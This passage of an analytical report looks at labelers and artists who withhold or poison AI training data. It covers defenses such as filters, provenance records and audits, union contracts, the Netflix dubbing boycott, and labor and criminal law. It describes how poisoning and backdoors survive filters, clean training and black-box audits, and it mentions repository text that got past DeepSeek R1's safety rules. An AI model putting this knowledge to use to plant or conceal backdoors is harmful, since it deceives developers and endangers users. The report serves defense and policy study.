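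A filter that wrongly discards 1% of clean text would throw away a trillion tokens in this example, about 3,500 for every poisoned one. Because filters flag unusual text, much of the loss would probably be things like small languages and specialist notation.

Tests on language models show that filters work against crude attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that two filters each caught every example containing an odd trigger word, though they also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. A subtler kind of poisoning survived all 11 data-level defenses they tried. Outside the laboratory, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety rules.

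Provenance records, which show where data came from, make it easier to repair the damage later. For each example, a developer can store the source, the date, every change made to it and, if a model wrote it, the model's name. If a contributor turns out to be a saboteur, the developer can find all of that person's work, remove it and retrain. Caps and slices based on contributors need the same information, so neither is possible if a vendor delivers labels without worker identifiers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of outside data suppliers, but say that researchers still need to find ways for suppliers to prove their data is sound.

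### Later training and tests of the finished model

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the bad data before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. Labelers can adapt a little more, since they may submit work every week and see which batches the buyer rejects.

General damage is easier to find and repair at this stage. A model that has become worse at programming will score worse on programming tests, and training it on more good examples will probably help. But the tests have to be sensitive enough, and the labels that Wu swapped barely changed the score on the usual accuracy test.

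Backdoors are harder to remove. Souly and colleagues tested clean training on one backdoor and found that it weakened only slowly. They call earlier research on the question inconclusive. In one study, backdoors that produced gibberish survived both instruction fine-tuning and preference training. In another, larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor. The later experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues also gave conflicting results on how much clean training helps, so a developer can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor.

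Testing may not reveal one either. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that tests of the finished model from the outside mostly missed the planted behavior. Screening the training data could identify poisoned examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data. This is a good reason to keep the training data after training ends.

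Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research group calls a rough note, lists defenses that developers still lack, including tamper-proof records of everything that goes into a model, and filters and audits that have withstood teams trying to defeat them. Nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. One proposal is to plant ten other triggers, train the model to ignore them, and hope that it also stops responding to the unknown one. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies audit their finished models but don't reliably prevent someone from secretly replacing a model already in use.

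Forethought mainly worries about foreign governments, company insiders and AI systems planting hidden loyalties in future, more capable models. A discontented labeler has much less access and usually a more modest aim, so redundancy and careful records would probably protect against labelers' sabotage better than advanced backdoor research would.

### Knowledge that was never supplied

None of these defenses restores what people withheld. If every financial adviser leaves out tax, every slice of the data has the same gap. A trusted set can reveal that the model handles tax badly, but only if someone who understands tax helped build the set. Even then, the developer would still have to get the missing knowledge from someone.

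Agreement-based methods can even make withholding more effective. If only one adviser includes tax in a rubric, a majority vote on the criteria would remove it. A developer who suspects withholding should have an expert examine unusual contributions before discarding them.

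## Which terms of work and legal rules change the conflict?

Since 2023, unions have won promises about AI from film studios, game companies, universities and AI developers. Most of these promises concern copies of a particular person or the use of AI at work, and few let people keep their own work out of AI training. US labor law protects employees, so it gives the least help to the many data labelers who are independent contractors.

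### What Hollywood's contracts cover

SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Its new film and television contract required producers to get consent and pay for a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a performer's voice or likeness. The contract didn't require consent to train AI on a performance. The union explained in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* that it couldn't get an outright ban on training and that no other guild had won a consent rule. Fortune (2023) reported that the writers' contract that year didn't stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned, though writers kept the right to argue that this exploited their work.

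The 2026 contracts require producers to tell unions about certain AI training licenses. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a producer must notify SAG-AFTRA in writing if an unrelated company pays the producer for a license to train a commercial, publicly available AI system on performances. If the union asks, the producer must also meet to discuss the license, including any payment to performers. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won a similar rule.

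Suppose a studio licenses 200 films to an AI company for $20 million. The studio has to tell the union and discuss the deal, but it doesn't have to share the money, and actors can't opt out. The requirement to notify the union and hold discussions doesn't apply if the studio trains its own model on the same films.

The contracts do more to protect performers' ability to strike. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 video game contract, which ended a strike of nearly a year, lets performers suspend their consent to new material made with their digital replicas during a strike, according to TRT World. Under the 2026 film and television contract, producers can't use a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires the performer's consent and the performer could refuse to work.

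These strike clauses may matter more than the notice rule. A contract that stops the firm from using the AI during a strike takes away the fallback that holds wages down in the model by Cullen and colleagues. In the earlier example with one worker, this would raise the second-period wage from 20 back to 50. But the clauses cover only replicas of particular performers, so a studio might still use an AI character that resembles nobody.

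The studios rejected a fee equal to a performer's pay for such characters, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. They agreed instead to use one in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value", which the contract doesn't define, and to bargain with the union first. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, predicted while asking members to approve the deal that this process would take about a month and discourage producers from trying. Members approved the deal with 91.4% in favor on a turnout of 19.3%, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*.

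### A boycott over one clause in Germany

German dubbing actors are the best example so far of people refusing work because of a training clause. In April 2025 Netflix agreed on AI rules with BFFS, a German actors' union. Under BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025), Netflix needs a performer's separate consent to imitate their recognizable voice in a role outside the agreed job, or to make a synthetic voice for such a role from their recordings. Under another clause, performers consent in advance to Netflix using their recordings to optimize and improve AI systems. The agreement set no specific pay for this, according to Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing*.

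It isn't clear how these clauses fit together. Suppose Netflix improves a speech model with recordings of 500 actors, and the model then produces a voice that resembles none of them. Each actor could argue that Netflix made the voice from their recordings and needs their consent. Netflix could reply that the actors had already agreed to let it use the recordings to improve its systems.

German voice actors began refusing Netflix work in early January 2026, according to heise online's *Dispute over AI clause*. Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026) describes the boycott as grassroots and quotes a spokesperson for the voice actors' association VDS, which holds that nobody should have to accept AI training to get work. Netflix warned that it might release its programs in Germany with subtitles only.

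The dispute also divided the performers' organizations. A law firm hired by VDS concluded that central clauses of the contract were invalid or unlawful, according to heise online's *Clauses in Netflix's new voice actor contract unlawful*. BFFS warned about the consequences of the boycott and published a reply by a retired law professor, who concluded that the firm had started from incorrect legal premises (Wandtke, 2026, *Gutachterliche Überprüfung des „Rechtsgutachtens Netflix AI Training“ der Kanzlei Spirit Legal*). No court seems to have settled the question. In September, VDS complained to Germany's competition authority and backed a data protection complaint in Berlin (Hesse, 2026, *Netflix unter Druck*). In November, dpa-AFX's *Synchronsprecher will gegen Netflix wegen Stimme in KI-Training klagen* (2026) reported that the voice actor Matti Klemm plans to sue Netflix.

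Higher pay hasn't ended the conflict between Netflix and dubbing actors over AI. Schock (2026) reports in *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* that, starting in 2027, Netflix will raise extra payments for dubbing actors on its most successful programs from €475,000 to €750,000 a year, but the AI clause will stay. All the actors on the top series would share about €71,000. These payments reward popular programs rather than AI training, so the case doesn't show that actors would refuse a good price for training.

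Peters (2026) reported in *Netflix schafft sich ab* that Netflix has replaced the regular German voices in series including *Lupin*. The voice actors have some power because viewers know their voices and notice when they change, whereas anonymous data labelers can't count on an audience to complain if they are replaced.

### Records that workers have already produced

People can't withhold work after their employer has stored it. When Spirit Airlines shut down in May 2026, it held an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Google offered $10 million for the airline's data to train AI, which is less than 2 cents per message. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) point out in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that the original sale agreement addressed customers' privacy but not employees'.

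*Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) describes the concessions the flight attendants' union won by objecting to the sale. Google agreed to exclude medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records, to remove identifying details and not to try to restore them. An independent assessor chosen jointly with the union will check the result. The union then dropped its objection, and a judge approved the sale in November.

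These terms protect privacy, but they don't address the fear of replacement. An AI agent can still learn the job from a message about how to rebook stranded passengers, even if the sender's name is deleted. A bill in Washington state would ban employers from selling such records even when they are anonymized (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). It would also cover workers without a union, who are the great majority.

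### Payment, job guarantees and behavior

In September 2026 Microsoft agreed with a national teachers' union not to train AI on school data (Bonk, 2026, *Microsoft strikes deal with national teachers union to not use school data*). In November the American Federation of Teachers announced a legally binding agreement with Anthropic on safety, privacy and transparency in schools (AFT, 2026). In both cases the union bargained directly with an AI developer, which may also be useful to other workers whose employer doesn't train the model.

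Other agreements offer payment with a right to refuse. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for three years' use in AI training. At least one, Daniel Kibblesmith, publicly turned it down. Many people in the 2026 experiment also refused a modest payment, a $10 bonus.

Job guarantees address the fear of replacement more directly. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, quoted in AFT's *AI Toolkit* (2026), forbids layoffs in union-represented positions "as a direct result" of using generative AI. The university could still leave a job empty after someone retires, or blame a layoff on falling enrollment. The guarantee also does little to protect pay, which falls in the model by Cullen and colleagues.

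Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these terms makes people less likely to withhold or spoil training data. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief written with union groups, credits bargaining with limits on surveillance and protection against job losses, but a union can win a clause without changing how its members work. Notice alone might increase withholding, as the treatment video did in the experiments by Cullen and colleagues. A company that gives notice and offers nothing else should expect more refusals, though that isn't a reason to keep people uninformed.

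### What US labor law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for seven workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing machine shop together. Employees who stopped work as a group to demand a say over AI training would probably have the same protection, but their employer could still hire permanent replacements, a power the Court recognized in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938).

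Employees generally lose this protection if they stay on the job and deliberately do less. In *Elk Lumber* (1950), men who loaded railcars slowed down after a pay cut to a pace they thought fair for the new wage. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that the company could fire them. But a slowdown isn't automatically illegal. In *NLRB v. Insurance Agents' International Union* (1960), the Supreme Court held that a union could use such tactics without necessarily violating its duty to bargain in good faith.

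The Board also generally denies protection to partial strikes, in which people keep working but refuse some of their duties. Employees who together switched off the recording on their work laptops but kept working might therefore have less protection than if they had walked out. This appears to be untested for AI training data.

Section 2(3) of the Act excludes independent contractors. The Board looks at the actual working relationship, not just what the company calls it, but a labeler may have to win a dispute over their status before getting any protection. The Communications Workers of America says that data workers are also spread across complex networks of contractors and that nondisclosure agreements discourage them from organizing.

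Contractors who strike together can face antitrust claims. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in private practice who had refused court-appointed cases until their fees rose. But in 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that antitrust law's exemption for labor disputes could cover jockeys even if they were contractors. The law remains unsettled for contract labelers who organize a data strike.

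### Rights to object in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some control over their data without requiring them to stop work. If a company justifies its use of personal data by its "legitimate interests", Article 21 lets a person object on grounds relating to their situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Article 7(4) also casts doubt on whether consent is freely given when a company makes it a condition of a contract that doesn't require the data. The German voice actors' complaint about compulsory consent raises the same concern.

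The right to object has limits. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts, partly because those users could object. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it may be little help to a financial adviser who wants to withdraw an anonymous rubric about retirement plans. An objection also doesn't automatically remove what a model has already learned, although Europe's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that they could order an unlawfully trained model to be deleted.

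Works councils, which represent employees inside a company, can delay a system before it starts collecting data. German employers need their works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, France, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council, though that ruling concerned the use of AI rather than training on employees' work.

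The EU's AI Act treats poisoning as a security problem for the developer. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring or medicine, to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. EU lawmakers moved to postpone most of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 15 doesn't make it an offense to supply bad data, but it may give developers another reason to monitor labelers closely.

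### Is it a crime to poison training data?

There seems to be no public record of a labeler, artist or website owner being prosecuted or sued for supplying poisoned training data to an AI developer. ByteDance's lawsuit against its former intern is the closest case, but the intern allegedly interfered with the training itself.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally cause "damage without authorization" to a computer by knowingly transmitting information. Damage includes "any impairment to the integrity" of data or a system. A prosecutor could argue that false labels fit this description. A labeler could answer that the company invited them to submit labels and that the computers worked as designed.

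Two appeals court decisions help the prosecutor somewhat. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), the court upheld the conviction of an IT employee who deleted files to harm the employer, even though the job included permission to delete files. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), another court allowed a company to sue a union whose members had flooded it with calls and emails. But those acts disrupted systems directly, whereas a false label causes damage only if a developer later trains on it.

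Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may fit poisoning better, because section 3 covers unauthorized acts meant to impair the "reliability" of data. In *DPP v. Lennon* (2006), a court held that a company's implied consent to receive email didn't cover millions of messages sent to disrupt its systems. Courts might reason the same way about labels sent to spoil a model.

A company can also sue paid labelers for fraud or breach of contract if they promise honest judgments and submit false ones. It would have trouble proving intent, and it might struggle to show that one labeler among hundreds caused a loss.

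An artist who posts a picture altered with Nightshade usually has no contract with the AI company whose crawler collects it, so a contract claim is unlikely. But courts haven't decided whether it is lawful to plant data to damage whoever collects it, or whether someone hurt by the resulting model could sue the person who planted the data.

| Act | Protection under US labor law | Other consequences |
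|---|---|---|
| Employees stop work together over AI training | Usually | The employer may hire permanent replacements |
| Employees keep working but jointly refuse recording | Probably not | Dismissal |
| An employee secretly leaves out useful knowledge | No | Dismissal, perhaps a contract claim |
| Contractors jointly refuse to label until pay rises | Usually none | Possible antitrust claim |
| A paid labeler submits false labels | No | Lost work, possible fraud or computer crime case |
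| An artist posts altered pictures on their own site | Doesn't apply | Untested |

### Do withholding and poisoning deserve the same verdict?

Scholars of data leverage start from unequal bargaining power, since a company can collect data from millions of people, none of whom can negotiate alone. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues therefore propose unions for people who supply data. Their argument depends less on effort than on who can set the terms, so it applies even to activities that hardly feel like a job, such as clicking on a search result. If laws and contracts offer people no way to refuse, they can do so by withholding their data.

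Critics object that poisoning a model harms bystanders. A nurse who asks a chatbot about a drug didn't take anyone's data and can't improve a labeler's pay. Defenders can reply that ordinary strikes also hurt bystanders, and many people still accept rail strikes. But passengers know the trains have stopped and can make other plans, while a nurse using a poisoned model gets an answer that looks normal. This difference is probably the strongest argument for judging poisoning more harshly than a strike.

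The same problem arises with safety training. A group that openly refuses to label dangerous requests leaves a gap the developer knows about, and the developer can delay the model or hire others. A labeler who secretly reverses the labels may help release a model that is less safe than the developer believes. The developer is responsible for testing what it sells, but that doesn't excuse someone who made the tests harder to pass and hid the reason.

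Deception is a harder issue, because secrecy can be the only protection for a worker with little power. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the political scientist James Scott described how poor Malaysian villagers used foot-dragging and feigned ignorance when open defiance was too dangerous. A contractor whom a vendor can drop overnight is better off than those villagers but has a similar reason to stay quiet. Labelers can also argue that they can't make an informed choice about what they help build, because vendors often hide the client's name.

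Critics reasonably reply that people who sabotage in secret make no demands, so the company can't end the sabotage by offering better terms. It also brings suspicion on honest colleagues, who may face more checks or lose work because their answers look unusual. These objections also apply to secret withholding, but less strongly, because someone who keeps a useful trick private puts nothing false into the model.

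Open withholding is therefore the easiest to defend. Whether secret withholding is defensible depends on what the worker agreed to provide and who relies on it. An accountant who doesn't volunteer a spreadsheet shortcut has probably wronged nobody, unless the employer paid for that shortcut. A pharmacist who sells a rubric as complete but deliberately omits a dangerous drug interaction is much closer to lying, even if every line of the rubric is true.

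Poisoning needs a stronger justification, though some cases are easier to justify than others. Glaze mainly hinders people trying to copy the artist's own style, whom the artist never promised to help. Nightshade can spoil pictures for people who copied nobody. A labeler who sells false safety judgments deceives the buyer and endangers strangers. Someone who poisons their own website could reduce the deception by clearly marking the affected pages so that careful developers could avoid them. The poison would then work mostly as a refusal to supply data, and would harm only the models of companies that ignored the warning and the people who use those models.
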